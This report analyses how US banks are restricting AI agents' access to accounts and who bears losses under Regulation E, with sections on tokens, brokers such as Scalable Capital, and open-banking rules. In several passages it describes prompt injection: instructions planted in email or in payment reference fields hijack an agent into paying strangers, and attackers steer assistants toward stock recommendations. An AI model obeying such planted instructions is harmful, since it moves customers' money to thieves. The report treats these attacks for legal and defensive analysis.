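- Regulators privately welcomed the restrictions. They worry about fraud, and they also worry about banks losing deposits, so their approval doesn't reveal which reason persuaded them.
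- Banks allow read-only access. A bank concerned only with deposits might forbid that too, since an agent that can see a balance can recommend a better account. Curinos' *How AI Agents Could Reshape Competition for Bank Deposits* argues that making comparison and switching easier could shift deposits even if agents never act alone. But many customers ignore good advice, so banks lose much less by allowing recommendations than by allowing transfers.

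The timing doesn't help much either. The restrictions came about five weeks after Muse launched, and Muse raised both fears. *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (International Business Times, 2026) notes that banks were also in other disputes over deposits at the time, including over the rewards that stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a steady value) may pay and over bank charters for crypto firms.

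Better evidence of why a bank blocks agents would come from a transfer that is safe for the customer but takes deposits away from the bank. Suppose an agent proposes moving $5,000 to the customer's own savings account at another bank, and she confirms the amount and destination on her phone. Her confirmation removes most of the security objections. If the bank still refused, but let the same agent move money into one of its own savings accounts, the refusal would be hard to defend on safety grounds. According to Curinos, at least one of the largest banks is reportedly testing its own agent that moves customers' money to better-paying options. Whether those options include accounts at other banks would be equally good evidence.

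On present evidence, banks are probably restricting agents both for security and to keep deposits. The security risks would justify limits on unvetted agents even if banks had no deposits to lose. But those risks don't justify a permanent ban on transfers that the customer has properly confirmed, and the prospect of losing deposits gives banks a reason to delay building a safe way to make those transfers.

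### If many agents move money at once

Slok argues that if every household used an agent to get the best return on its cash, banks could lose much of the cheap funding they use for loans, and this would threaten the whole financial system, not just bank profits. Lubnina mentions academics who fear that agents could act in step. If they did, the money could leave very quickly.

Suppose one million customers of a bank have agents, each able to move $5,000. If each agent has a 1% chance of moving the money on a given day and acts independently, about 10,000 agents will move it, and about $50 million will leave the bank. The number of agents that do so will rarely differ from 10,000 by more than about 300. If all the agents instead react to the same signal, which has a 1% chance of appearing on a given day, the average daily outflow is still $50 million, but nothing leaves on most days and $5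 billion leaves on a day when the signal appears.

Real agents would fall somewhere between these extremes. Many might run on the same AI model, read the same news and consult the same table of interest rates, which would make their decisions more alike than their owners' decisions. But customers would still have different balances, bills and instructions. Thousands of agents might also move cash at the same time on a regular schedule, for example back to checking accounts just before rent is due, but a bank could predict and prepare for these surges.

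Bank runs can happen without AI. In early 2023, customers took more than $220 billion out of midsize US banks in four weeks and sought safety at the biggest ones, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AI and Digital Transformation Trends in Banking Analyzed in New Report* (2025). Agents could make such a run faster and extend it to insured deposits. People whose deposits are fully insured have little reason to flee a weak bank, but an agent looking for a higher rate would move insured money too.

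Experts told Crosman (2026) that bank runs driven by AI agents are possible but unlikely any time soon because of technical hurdles and customers' inertia. Daily transfer limits and the time many transfers take to settle would also slow a run.

Refusing agents at login only partly protects a bank against a run. A customer can link a checking account to a savings account at another bank and have that bank pull the money across, without any agent logging in to the first bank. Holding payments works well when only a few are suspicious, but if a bank suddenly delayed transfers for hundreds of thousands of customers, some would conclude that it had run out of cash and try to withdraw the rest of their money.

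## New account terms and who pays when an agent errs

In October and November 2026, several large US banks told customers they would be responsible for whatever an outside AI agent did in their accounts. Some wrote this into their online banking contracts, and others sent warnings. But a federal rule called Regulation E limits what a customer can lose to unauthorised transfers from a personal account, and a bank can't remove that protection by contract. Who pays for an agent's mistake therefore depends largely on whether the transfer counts as unauthorised under the rule.

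### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November. They apply, without a signature, to anyone who kept using the service after that date, according to the bank's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026).

According to the summary, the bank "may" treat requests from a third-party AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. The contract appears stricter. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes its new Section 15, under which an agent's instructions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". A customer who read only the summary might expect the bank to decide case by case.

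Wells Fargo tolerates agents but reserves the right to block some of them and can require customers to register the ones they use. Customers use agents at their own risk, and the bank does not review what the agents do. The contract therefore treats an agent's payment as the customer's own, even if the agent acted on manipulated inputs such as a prompt injection.

Much of this extends an older rule about people. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) let a customer appoint a delegate, such as an adult child, to use the account. The bank treated the delegate's transactions as authorised, including those the customer "did not want or intend", until the customer told the bank and it had a reasonable opportunity to act. But each delegate needed a separate username and password, and the customer could limit some users to viewing, a limit that doesn't apply to an agent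 using the customer's own password.

The new terms go furthest on withdrawing permission. The customer must revoke the agent's permission in time, keep proof and show it to the bank on request. The customer remains responsible until the bank learns of the withdrawal. Wells Fargo seems to be the first bank to ask for such proof, according to American Banker reporting cited in *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026), an article for the Swedish business site Realtid. A spokesperson told American Banker that customers can grant and withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, so the bank can't always see when they do.

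This is a good reason to require notice, but a weaker one to require proof that the customer also revoked the agent's permission with its operator, since the bank can disable the old password once the customer calls. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that she told the agent to stop but it carried on. Under Wells Fargo's terms, the answer seems to depend on whether the customer also told the bank.

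### Citi

In November, Citi (2026) added a section on third-party AI agents to its *Online User Agreement*. The section "cautions" customers against using them but doesn't forbid it. In October, however, Citi was reported to be refusing outside agents' logins. This is consistent with the agreement, because Citi reserves the right to cut off any agent without notice. Citi can also hold customers responsible for agents it doesn't detect.

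The new terms at Citi and Wells Fargo do not ban agents. The two banks adopted them a month after Barmann (2026) wrote on 22 October, in *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts*, that banks were rewriting their terms "to ban" agents.

If a customer gives an agent her login details or gives it access in some other way, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised by her, even actions that conflict with her instructions or exceed the authority she gave. She has to monitor the agent, and Citi disclaims any obligation to investigate whether the agent's actions were valid.

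The most far-reaching sentence covers leaks. If the login details she gave the agent are "further shared, leaked, or otherwise distributed", Citi treats anything done with them as authorised too. Under this sentence, if thieves broke into the operator's servers, copied the stored passwords and emptied her account, the theft would count as authorised by her.

Colliander, citing TechCrunch, reports that Citi's customers bear the loss if the AI tool leaks their login details or someone hacks it. The contract supports this, although it does not mention hacking. A break-in that exposed passwords would be a leak, and the clause on unintended actions would probably cover a hijacked agent.

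Citi makes an exception for what the law requires, but states it only in the sentence about the agent's errors, not in the one about leaked login details. The law applies in both cases, though a customer who read only the sentence about leaks wouldn't know that.

Citi also defines an AI agent very broadly, covering software that acts on the customer's behalf or instruction even if the action is "non-autonomous". Read literally, this includes an ordinary password manager with no AI in it, so if its maker were breached, Citi could treat a thief's login as the customer's own. A court would probably read the definition more narrowly, because the section's heading refers to artificial intelligence. Faisal makes a similar point about the breadth of Wells Fargo's definition, which could cover a scheduled bookkeeping script.

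Citi's new section doesn't explain how to withdraw an agent's permission. Another part of the agreement tells customers to notify the bank immediately if they think someone has compromised their password, but neither part states that notifying the bank ends their responsibility for the agent. The new section also exempts AI tools that Citi provides, so a customer could face different terms for the same mistake depending on who provided the agent.

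### JPMorgan, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens

JPMorgan changed its digital services terms on 27 October. According to Colliander, the terms bar third parties from logging in with a customer's details, and a customer who lets an outside AI in anyway bears all the risks and losses, even when the agent does something unintended. This is the clearest ban among the six banks.

The March version of JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026) already gave customers some responsibility for other users, since customers accepted its terms whenever they let another person or entity use the service on their behalf. The bank's website *Terms of Use* list AI agents, scripts and any other tool "designed to circumvent any restriction" as means of unauthorised entry. It isn't clear whether the quoted words apply to the whole list. If they do, the rule would cover an agent that disguises itself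 but perhaps not one that openly uses a password the customer supplied.

On 27 October, Bank of America warned customers about sharing passwords. Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) groups it with JPMorgan and Citi, but these reports describe only a warning from Bank of America, not a new contract term. A warning may help the bank show that a customer knew the risk, but it doesn't by itself change who pays.

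Colliander says that PNC changed its terms in the same week as Citi, and that Citizens emailed its customers a similar message. He doesn't give either bank's wording, so it's unclear from his description whether the banks ban agents or only disclaim responsibility for them.

| | Wells Fargo | Citi | JPMorgan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are outside agents allowed? | Yes, but the bank may block them | The bank cautions against them and may block them | Not with the customer's login details |
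| Whose act is an agent's payment? | The customer's | The customer's | The customer bears the loss |
| What if someone hijacks the agent or steals the password from it? | The customer answers for a hijacked agent | The customer answers for both | The customer accepts all risks |
| How does permission end? | The customer revokes it, keeps proof and tells the bank | The section on agents has no procedure | Colliander mentions no procedure |

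All three contracts treat an agent's instructions much like the customer's own, so a customer who asks an agent to pay this month's bills is responsible for the payees the agent picks.

### What Regulation E covers

Regulation E is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that implements the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. It covers most electronic payments from a consumer's account, including online bill payments and debit card purchases, but generally not bank wires.

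Under the rule, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The rule excludes transfers initiated by a person to whom the consumer "furnished" an access device, meaning a card, code or other means of getting into the account. Wells Fargo's May agreement defines an access device almost identically and adds that it includes a username and password.

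The exception applies even if that person goes beyond what the consumer allowed. Suppose a man gives his sister his debit card and PIN to withdraw $50, and she takes $500. According to the rule's official commentary, he is fully liable unless he had already told the bank that she was no longer allowed to make transfers.

Banks apply the same reasoning to AI agents. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), whose members include the largest US banks, argues that a consumer who gives someone payment credentials may be liable for transactions she did not intend that person to make. By extension, it argues that she may have to pay for her AI agent's mistakes. The CBA represents the companies that would otherwise bear these losses, but its account of how the exception works for people matches the commentary.

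The "liability transfer" that Lubnina attributed to JPMorgan's management comes from the same reasoning. Beliūnas uses the phrase for what Regulation E does when a customer shares a password. The phrase reasonably describes payments made by the person who got the password, but it is misleading if it suggests that sharing a password once makes the customer liable for every later theft.

The exception doesn't apply when someone got the card or code from the consumer by fraud or robbery. Carelessness, such as writing a PIN on the card, doesn't increase the consumer's liability.

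The exception also ends when the consumer notifies the bank that transfers by that person are no longer authorised. She can give notice in person, by phone or in writing, and it counts once she has taken the steps reasonably necessary to inform the bank, even if the message never reaches the right employee. The rule doesn't require her to show that she has cancelled the person's permission.

### The $50, $500 and 60-day limits

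If a transfer is unauthorised, the consumer's share of the loss depends on how quickly she tells the bank. When she reports a lost or stolen access device within two business days of learning about it, she pays at most $50. If she waits longer, the most she can owe is

min($500, min($50, *A*) + *B*)

Here *A* is the amount taken during those two business days, and *B* is the amount taken after them but before she tells the bank. The bank can count money in *B* only if it shows that a report within those two days would have prevented the loss.

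Suppose a customer learns on Monday that a thief has stolen her password, and she reports the theft on Friday. If the thief takes $3,000 on Tuesday, *A* is $3,000 and *B* is zero, so she owes $50. If he takes the money on Thursday instead, *A* is zero and *B* is $3,000, and she may owe $500.

The consumer has a separate deadline of 60 days from when the bank sends a statement to report any unauthorised transfer on it. If she misses it, her liability is unlimited for transfers made after the deadline that a timely report would have prevented. For example, a thief might test an account by taking $40, which appears on a statement sent on 1 September. If the consumer hasn't reported the $40 by 31 October and the thief takes $3,000 on 10 November, she could lose the whole $3,000.

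This matters because a customer who lets an agent pay her bills may also stop reading her statements. The agent could check them for her, but it might not flag a payment it made itself.

### How far a contract can go

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act voids any contract term that waives a consumer's rights under it. A bank can offer more protection than the Act requires but not less. It also has the burden of proving that a disputed transfer was authorised.

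The CFPB applied this in guidance it published in 2021, writing that a bank can't rely on a contract term that waives a consumer's protection because she shared account information with a third party. It also accepted that a consumer may sometimes have given the third party actual authority. The guidance doesn't bind courts, and the CFPB can withdraw it, but the law on waivers would remain.

Banks can argue that their new terms waive no customer rights, because the exception already makes a customer liable if she gave an agent her password and it paid the wrong person. This argument is plausible for ordinary mistakes.

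That argument is much less convincing for Citi's sentence about leaked login details. A thief who steals passwords from an agent company didn't get them from the customer, and she gave him no authority. Citi could argue that she made the theft possible by sharing her password, but this sounds like a claim that she was careless, and Regulation E doesn't allow carelessness to increase a customer's liability. If she challenged the clause over money taken from a personal account, she would probably have a strong case.

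Despite the disclaimer about investigations, a bank must investigate when a consumer reports an unauthorised transfer in time, even if the contract treats the transfer as authorised. It usually has 10 business days, or up to 45 days if it provisionally returns the money.

A clause that a court would not enforce can still save a bank money. A customer who reads that she authorised everything her agent did may not file a claim, and a claims employee may reject one by quoting the contract. The exception for applicable law is accurate, but it helps only customers who know the law.

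### Is an AI agent a "person"?

The exception applies to a "person" who received the means of access. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation. Software is neither, but the company that operates a cloud agent is an organisation. A bank can therefore argue that the customer gave her password to the company, which then initiated the transfer through its software.

Citi refers to login details reaching "other persons or AI agents", and a customer's lawyer could quote this wording to argue that Citi itself distinguishes AI agents from persons. That wouldn't settle what the federal rule means, and the company behind the agent would still be a person.

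The argument that software isn't a person may also harm the customer. A transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer initiates it. If the agent is only a tool, like a browser, the bank can say that the customer initiated the transfer herself. She would then have no protection under this part of the rule.

The exception is harder to apply when the agent runs on the customer's laptop. She may have logged in herself and never given a password to any company, and if the software is free and open-source, there may be no operator. It then isn't clear that she furnished anything to anyone. The bank's better argument would be that she used a tool and is responsible for what it did.

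Colliander reports that, as of 23 November, neither regulators nor courts had decided whether an AI agent falls within the exception. Under most of these readings, the customer pays when an agent strays from her instructions, whether it counts as her helper or her tool. The choice of reading matters more when someone else has taken control of the agent.

### Does the exception cover a hijacked agent?

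Suppose a customer gives her nephew her password so that he can pay her bills, and a scammer tricks him into paying a forged invoice. Under the exception, she bears the loss because her nephew initiated the payment and she had furnished him with the password.

If malicious software takes over her browser while she is logged in and pays a criminal, the payment is much more likely to count as an unauthorised transfer, because she didn't initiate it or give the criminal access. The $50 limit could then apply.

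Like the nephew, a hijacked agent had permission to use the account and followed false information, but it also carried out an outsider's instructions, as the infected browser did. The legal question is whether the attacker or the agent's operator "initiated" the transfer, and Regulation E doesn't define that word.

The bank's strongest fact is that the attacker never had the password. The payment came through a login that the customer had set up on purpose, and to the bank it may have looked like any other payment by the agent. The bank would add that it had warned her and can't inspect the pages her agent reads.

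The customer's strongest point is that neither she nor the operator chose to make the payment. Only the attacker did, without authority from anyone. She could add that the exception for fraud exists because a consumer shouldn't lose protection when a criminal gets into her account by deception. But the commentary on fraud is about someone who obtains the access device, and here the attacker only influenced the software that held it.

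The bank probably has the better argument if the agent ran on a company's servers using a password the customer had supplied, because those facts fit the wording of the exception. The customer has a stronger case if the agent ran in her own browser and nobody else held the password. This would be odd, because banks have the most trouble detecting agents that run in the customer's own browser. A court could also reject this distinction and treat all hijacked agents alike.

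### A $3,000 loss in three versions

Suppose a customer has given a cloud assistant her bank password. She asks it to pay $3,000 in rent from her personal account.

**The agent makes a mistake.** It picks her former landlord from her saved payees and sends him the money. He has spent it and won't pay it back.

She would probably bear the $3,000 loss, unless she could recover it from the landlord or the assistant's operator. The bank would say she is liable because she gave the assistant the password and authority to pay rent, even though it chose the wrong payee. She would reply that she never authorised a payment to this man and got no benefit from it, but the commentary makes a consumer fully liable when a helper exceeds the authority she gave.

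**An attacker hijacks the agent.** The assistant searches her email for the landlord's account number, reads an instruction the attacker planted there, and pays $3,000 to a stranger.

The bank would again rely on the shared password and treat the attack as a risk of using the assistant. The customer would say that the stranger initiated the payment through the assistant and that she had never given him access. If she won and had reported the payment promptly, she would owe at most $50. She could also argue that she owed nothing, because the $50 limit applies to loss or theft and her password was neither lost nor stolen.

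The name she gave for the payee may not help her get the money back. Under Citi's agreement, the receiving bank may rely on the account number alone, and the transfer may be final even if the number doesn't belong to the named payee.

**The agent sends money after the customer has notified the bank.** On Monday a customer phones her bank and says her AI assistant may no longer make transfers. On Tuesday the assistant logs in with her saved password and sends $3,000 to her former landlord.

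The exception has now ended, so the assistant's payment is unauthorised. Since the limits count only money taken before notice, she should owe nothing. The bank might argue that it hadn't had a reasonable opportunity to act or, at Wells Fargo, that she can't prove she revoked the assistant's permission, but Regulation E requires neither for the exception to end. A better defence would be that she phoned about something else and never clearly withdrew permission.

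A record of the call could settle that dispute. Citi tells customers that it may record their conversations with its employees, so the bank may hold the best evidence. The customer should still write down the time of the call and follow up with a message through the bank's website.

If she had cancelled the assistant in its own app on Monday without telling the bank, her position would be much weaker, because the exception lasts until the bank receives notice. Wells Fargo's terms and federal law largely agree on this point.

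| | Customer's loss if the bank is right | Customer's loss if she is right | Who has the stronger case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's mistake | $3,000 | $0 to $50 | The bank |
| Prompt injection | $3,000 | $0 to $50 | Unsettled, probably the bank for a cloud agent |
| Payment after notice to the bank | $3,000 | $0 | The customer |

The middle column assumes that she reports the loss promptly.

In all three versions, nobody disputes what happened. In a real case, the bank has to prove that the customer gave the assistant her password, and a login from an unfamiliar cloud browser might equally be a thief's. Detection can also help after a loss, because a bank that can identify the assistant and show that it had used the account for months would have better evidence.

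This also gives customers a reason not to tell the bank about an AI assistant, since doing so may give the bank the fact it needs to reject their claim. But staying quiet could mislead the bank's fraud team and delay action against an attacker, and lying about the assistant could itself be fraud.

### Could the agent's operator have to pay?

The company that runs the agent is often best placed to prevent a mistake or find out how it happened. The customer might claim against the company for negligence or breach of contract, though the company's terms may limit what she can recover.

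Regulation E may also give the customer a claim against the company that provides the assistant. A company that doesn't hold the consumer's account can still have most of a bank's duties under the rule if it provides an electronic transfer service, issues an access device for the account and has no agreement with the bank about that access. The customer could argue that her login to the assistant is an access device because she can use it to send money from her bank account.

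The operator would reply that it offers a general assistant, not a payment service, and that the bank issued the only password that opens the account. The argument against the operator would probably be stronger if its product advertises bill payment than if it can merely operate any website. If the argument succeeded, the customer might be able to claim from the operator after a hijacking, but she would still have to show that the transfer was unauthorised.

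### Accounts and payments with less protection

Regulation E doesn't protect business accounts. Faisal notes that Wells Fargo's agreement states this directly, and that its new section on agents also applies to business banking. The reservation for applicable law may therefore protect a shop owner whose agent sends $3,000 to the wrong supplier much less than it would protect a consumer. Citi's agreement also covers sole proprietors and other small businesses.

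State commercial law mainly governs bank wires, even those from personal accounts, and under it the bank's security procedure often determines who bears the loss. Citi's customers agree that its procedures are "commercially reasonable" and that they are bound by any transfer the bank verifies using those procedures. A customer who forwards a code to her agent may help it pass the procedure, so the same mistake could cost her more by wire than by an ordinary online payment.

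### Regulators look at the terms

On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks unfairly try to hold customers liable for what AI agents do. PYMNTS qualified the news with "reportedly", and its summary names no agency. It describes a closer look at the banks' policies, not an enforcement action or a new rule.

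The CFPB and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) would both have clear reasons to be involved. The CFPB writes Regulation E and supervises the largest banks' compliance with it. The OCC oversees national banks, including the main banking units of all six firms.

Federal consumer law also defines a practice as "unfair" if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The banks could say that customers can avoid the risk by not sharing their passwords, especially after several warnings. Consumer advocates could answer that customers have no practical way to test an agent for prompt injection, and that once the operator has their passwords, they can do nothing about a leak there.

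Regulators reportedly welcomed the October restrictions in private, but they could still object to terms that make customers pay for losses caused by unvetted agents the bank fails to stop. Citi's sentence about leaked passwords would be an obvious one to challenge first because it goes furthest beyond the exception in Regulation E.

Financial services lawyers said in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* that the growing use of agents could test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation. But a clear answer from the courts may take years. Wells Fargo's and JPMorgan Chase's 2026 agreements send most disputes to arbitration, where decisions are often private and don't bind later cases. Wells Fargo's customers also give up the right to bring a class action, and few people would hire a lawyer over $3,000. CFPB guidance on whether a hijacked agent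 falls within the exception would probably help customers and banks sooner than a lawsuit.

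## Giving agents access without the customer's password

JPMorgan and Citi refuse agents that use a customer's password, but they let customers share account data through approved companies. In the US, this sharing usually goes through an aggregator and uses an access token. Plaid (2026), the largest aggregator, says half of Americans with a bank account have used its connections, so many customers already know the procedure from budgeting and payment apps.

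### From the bank's login page to the agent

Suppose a customer wants Muse, Meta's assistant, to see her checking account. If her bank issues tokens, the connection works roughly like this:

1. She opens the finance features in Muse and agrees to connect an account. A Plaid window appears, and she picks her bank from a list.
2. Plaid sends her to the bank's own login page or phone app. She enters her password and any code there, so neither Plaid nor Meta receives them.
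3. The bank shows her who wants the data, and she chooses which accounts to share.
4. The bank sends her back to Plaid with a short-lived authorisation code. Plaid's server proves its identity to the bank and exchanges the code for an access token.
5. Plaid requests her data with the token. The bank's server checks that the token is valid and covers the request, then sends the data, which Plaid passes on to Meta.
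6. To stop the sharing, she cancels the connection in Plaid Portal, Plaid's website for managing connections, or on the bank's site if it offers this.

Each token has a scope, which lists what its holder may do, such as read the balance of one account. Each token also expires, sometimes within minutes or hours, but the aggregator can usually renew it until the customer's consent runs out.

The agent's operator normally holds a separate token issued by the aggregator. Replit, a platform for building software with an AI agent, stores a Plaid token for each person who links an account and uses it when the agent requests data.

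The four Plaid products that McGuirk names behind Muse's finance features all supply data, and none of them moves money.

In some connections through an aggregator, the aggregator still receives the customer's bank password. According to Google's *Manage your accounts linked with Plaid (US only)*, a help page for Google Pay, Plaid collects and uses customers' bank login information. If a bank has no token system, the customer may have to type her password into Plaid's window so that Plaid can log in for her. Plaid then gets the password, but the agent doesn't. She can usually tell whether she is giving her password to the bank or to another company by checking whether the login page has the bank's own web address.

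### What a token prevents

The bank's server enforces the scope, so the limit applies whatever the AI model does. In the earlier example of the $900 transfer, an attacker's message caused the agent to pay the wrong account. If the agent's token had covered only data, the bank would have rejected the payment.

Tokens also make a break-in at an agent company easier to handle, because Plaid or the bank could cancel the tokens without customers having to change their passwords.

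The customer is also in a better legal position. If a thief later empties her account, the bank can't argue that she gave her password to an agent, and nobody could have used a read-only token to make the transfer.

### What can still go wrong

Bank transactions can show where someone works, which doctor they see and when they get paid. Canceling a token stops new requests but doesn't delete data the operator has already copied.

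A court suspended the federal rule on sharing bank data with aggregators before its first deadline, so the rule is a poor explanation for the sharing so far. In the opinion piece *Your bank data are being stolen*, Marchand (2026) argues that the rule forced banks to share data and so raised the risk of identity theft. Each extra copy of the data does give thieves another target.

The operator may also have its own uses for the data. Muse carries no advertising, but Meta is exploring ways to earn money from commerce, Axios reported. A company that knows a customer's balance and earns money when she shops has a reason to encourage her to spend, though there is no evidence that Meta has used bank data this way.

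Sometimes the agent receiving the data works for a business rather than the customer. PYMNTS's *Plaid Gives Sierra’s AI Agents Live Access to Bank Accounts* (2026) describes customer-service agents that can ask to connect a customer's bank account during a conversation, such as one about refinancing a loan. Sharing the data may speed up the application, but a customer who needs the loan may not feel free to refuse.

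A data link can carry planted text as well. Someone who sends the customer a small payment may be able to write a message in the reference field, and the agent may read it along with her other transactions. The agent can't act on the message by moving money through the link, but it may have other tools, such as email.

The read-only limit therefore applies only to Muse's connection to the bank account. Muse also has its own browser and can shop through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. More than one million businesses accept Link directly. For other businesses, Link gives Muse a single-use card number limited to the purchase the customer approved. Using Link is much safer than handing over a bank password, but Muse can't use it to pay a landlord who accepts only bank transfers.

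An agent with no other tools can still influence what happens to the money. If a customer follows its bad advice and makes a transfer herself, the bank sees an ordinary payment.

### Scalable Capital and trades that need approval

Scalable Capital, a German bank and broker with more than a million clients, lets agents do more than Plaid's link lets Muse do. On 25 August 2026 it began letting clients connect assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to their accounts. The assistants can prepare trades but can't make payments or withdrawals.

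Scalable connects agents directly, without an aggregator, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. According to Scalable Capital (2026), a client turns the feature on in the security settings, logs in with her Scalable credentials and confirms with a second factor. She must log in again at regular intervals. According to the company's product page, *Agentic Investing*, she can choose read-only, restricted or full access and switch the connection off at any time.

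In one of Scalable's examples, a client asks how much to save each month to have €25,000 in ten years, assuming a 7% annual return. The answer is about €145, and the assistant can prepare a savings plan for that amount. Before any trade, Scalable provides cost or product information, which someone must explicitly confirm. The client then approves the order in Scalable's app. Clients can deposit and withdraw money only on the website or in the app.

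These limits would stop a hijacked assistant from sending a client's savings to a thief, but the client could still lose money on a bad trade. An attacker who already owned shares in an obscure company could try to make many assistants recommend them, then sell when the price rose. A client who reads the approval screen has a chance to notice the unfamiliar name.

The size of a trade also needs checking. *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers* (Hong, 2026) describes a test by the investment firm Elm Wealth. The firm gave four AI models historical newspaper front pages and asked them to make simulated trades without knowing how markets had reacted. Over about 200 sessions, Claude beat human players 76% of the time, ChatGPT 63%, Grok 51% and Gemini 43%.

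The models were much worse at deciding how much to bet. Their average positions in stocks were 7 to 12 times their capital. At 10 times capital, a 5% fall in the market wipes out half of it, and US stocks have moved by more than 5% on 23 days since 2000. Most Scalable clients presumably don't take such large positions, and the test didn't involve Scalable's service. But it suggests that clients should check the amount at least as carefully as the name of the investment.

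Scalable doesn't review or monitor the assistants, and clients bear the risk. The new terms at US banks are similar, but Scalable's approach is easier to defend because the client approves each order.

Her approval might become a formality if she trusts the assistant. But people may be slow to connect one at all. Scalable's co-chief executive, Erik Podzuweit, called the service a "first step" and said many people might still hesitate to let ChatGPT look at or manage their portfolios (Sims, *German broker Scalable opens investment platform to major AI chatbots*).

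Some American brokers go further and let agents trade. Finance Magnates' *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* sorts brokers' services into read-only access, trades that a person approves, and autonomous trading in a separate sub-account. Interactive Brokers connected Claude to its 4.75 million customer accounts on 1 June and sent every order the agent prepared to a tab where the customer had to approve it. The broker's *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* now also advertises autonomous trading within a dedicated "AI Partition". Such a partition can limit how much money an agent puts at risk without requiring the customer to check each trade. A bank could limit payments in a similar way by giving an agent access only to a separate account with, say, $300 in it.

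### How tokens replaced many shared passwords

US banks had a similar dispute over budgeting apps. Services such as Mint, which launched in 2007, asked customers for their bank usernames and passwords. Software logged in as the customer and copied the figures from the bank's web pages, a method called screen scraping. Scraping often failed when a bank redesigned its site. The app or its aggregator also held a password that allowed far more than viewing a balance.

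Banks objected to the risk and to the server load from automated logins. In 2015, several large banks restricted the aggregators' access, which left some customers with out-of-date figures in their apps. In his spring 2016 letter to shareholders, JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon warned that customers who gave out their passwords might have to bear the loss if someone misused them. Banks made a similar argument about AI agents in October 2026.

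The banks and the data companies then began to agree on a replacement. In January 2017, JPMorgan and Intuit, which owned Mint at the time, announced a deal to share data through a dedicated interface, with the customer's permission and without storing her password. Other banks and aggregators made similar deals, and tokens gradually replaced much of the scraping. The change suited most budgeting apps because they could get largely the same data more reliably.

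### The open banking rule

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to obtain their financial data electronically. In October 2024 the CFPB issued a rule to implement this right. The rule required banks to transfer the data without charge, as RegReport reported in *Final rule mandates no charge for transferring personal financial data* (2024). A third party could collect data for up to a year before it had to ask the consumer to renew consent.

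The rule hasn't been repealed, but the CFPB can't enforce it. Bank trade groups sued on the day the CFPB finalised it. According to *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands*, a guide by Bloom Credit, which sells data-sharing technology to banks, a federal court in Kentucky suspended the deadlines on 29 October 2025 and barred enforcement while the CFPB reconsiders the rule. The largest banks would otherwise have had to comply from 1 April 2026. An appeals court has also paused the appeals.

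The CFPB sent a new proposal to the White House for review on 6 August 2026, and the review was still under way in October. Reviews normally take up to 90 days, in this case until early November, but they can last longer. The CFPB can't publish the proposal and invite comments until the review ends, so a final rule is probably still months away.

For now, an agent's access to bank data depends mainly on contracts between banks and aggregators, so agent companies can rely on it less than banks' public support for it might suggest. Meta declined to tell Hong whether Muse could still help with people's finances if more banks restricted agents.

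The new rule could also settle which agent companies have a right to the data. One of the CFPB's four questions is who can act as a consumer's "representative", as quoted in PYMNTS's *CFPB Presses to Rewrite Open Banking Rule*. The Dodd-Frank Act's definition of a consumer includes an "agent" acting for an individual, but Congress wrote that in 2010 and meant a legal agent, not software. A company that runs an AI agent could still argue that it represents its customer.

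Banks wanted to limit the right to companies with a fiduciary duty to the customer, which generally means they must put her interests first. This would protect customers from self-interested advice, but many agent companies would probably be reluctant to accept the duty. People in the industry expected the CFPB to leave this requirement out, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Likely to Take Quicker Route in Revising Open Banking Rule*.

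New York could set its own rules. Two bills introduced there in March 2026 would ban fees for sharing data, cover small businesses and allow penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Bloom Credit says they would also apply to out-of-state banks with customers in New York. Both were still in committee in October.

### What banks charge for data

In the summer of 2025, JPMorgan sent aggregators a list of proposed fees for access to its customers' data, Columbia Gorge News reported. The bank argued the fees were appropriate because it pays for the data-sharing tools and security. It has since reached deals with Plaid and similar companies, according to Bloomberg Government.

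The 2024 rule would have banned such fees, but the CFPB is reconsidering the ban. The CFPB was considering letting banks charge after a certain number of free requests, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr, cited in PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026). The proposal's text was not public, so the number of free requests and any price cap were unknown.

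A fee per request could cost the operator of an agent more than the operator of a budgeting app, because an agent may check an account more often. In a 30-day month, an app that checks a balance once a day makes 30 requests, while an agent that checks it every hour makes 720. If the first 30 requests were free and each later one cost a cent (invented figures), the app's operator would pay nothing and the agent's operator would pay $6.90 a month for that one account, which would be a serious expense if the agent were free to use.

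The operator could check less often, or the bank could send an alert only when the balance changes. But logging in with the customer's password would avoid the fee, so high fees could encourage the password sharing that banks want to end. If access were free, banks would pay for every request and operators would have little reason to limit their requests.

Berry (2026) reports in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* that experts expected a lawsuit whatever the CFPB proposes, and that the fee terms would determine whether banks or financial technology companies sue. In Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026), Ballard Spahr's lawyers call fees a small part of the whole system. They expect that banks will probably still have to build data interfaces, and that companies receiving the data will still have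 to protect it.

### Will read-only access be enough?

Whether customers go back to sharing passwords depends on what they want an agent to do.

| Task | Can an agent do it with read-only access? | Other options without sharing the bank password |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which credit card to pay off first | Yes | None needed |
| Warn that an account is running low | Yes, if the data are recent | The bank's own alerts |
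| Buy groceries | No | A wallet or single-use card |
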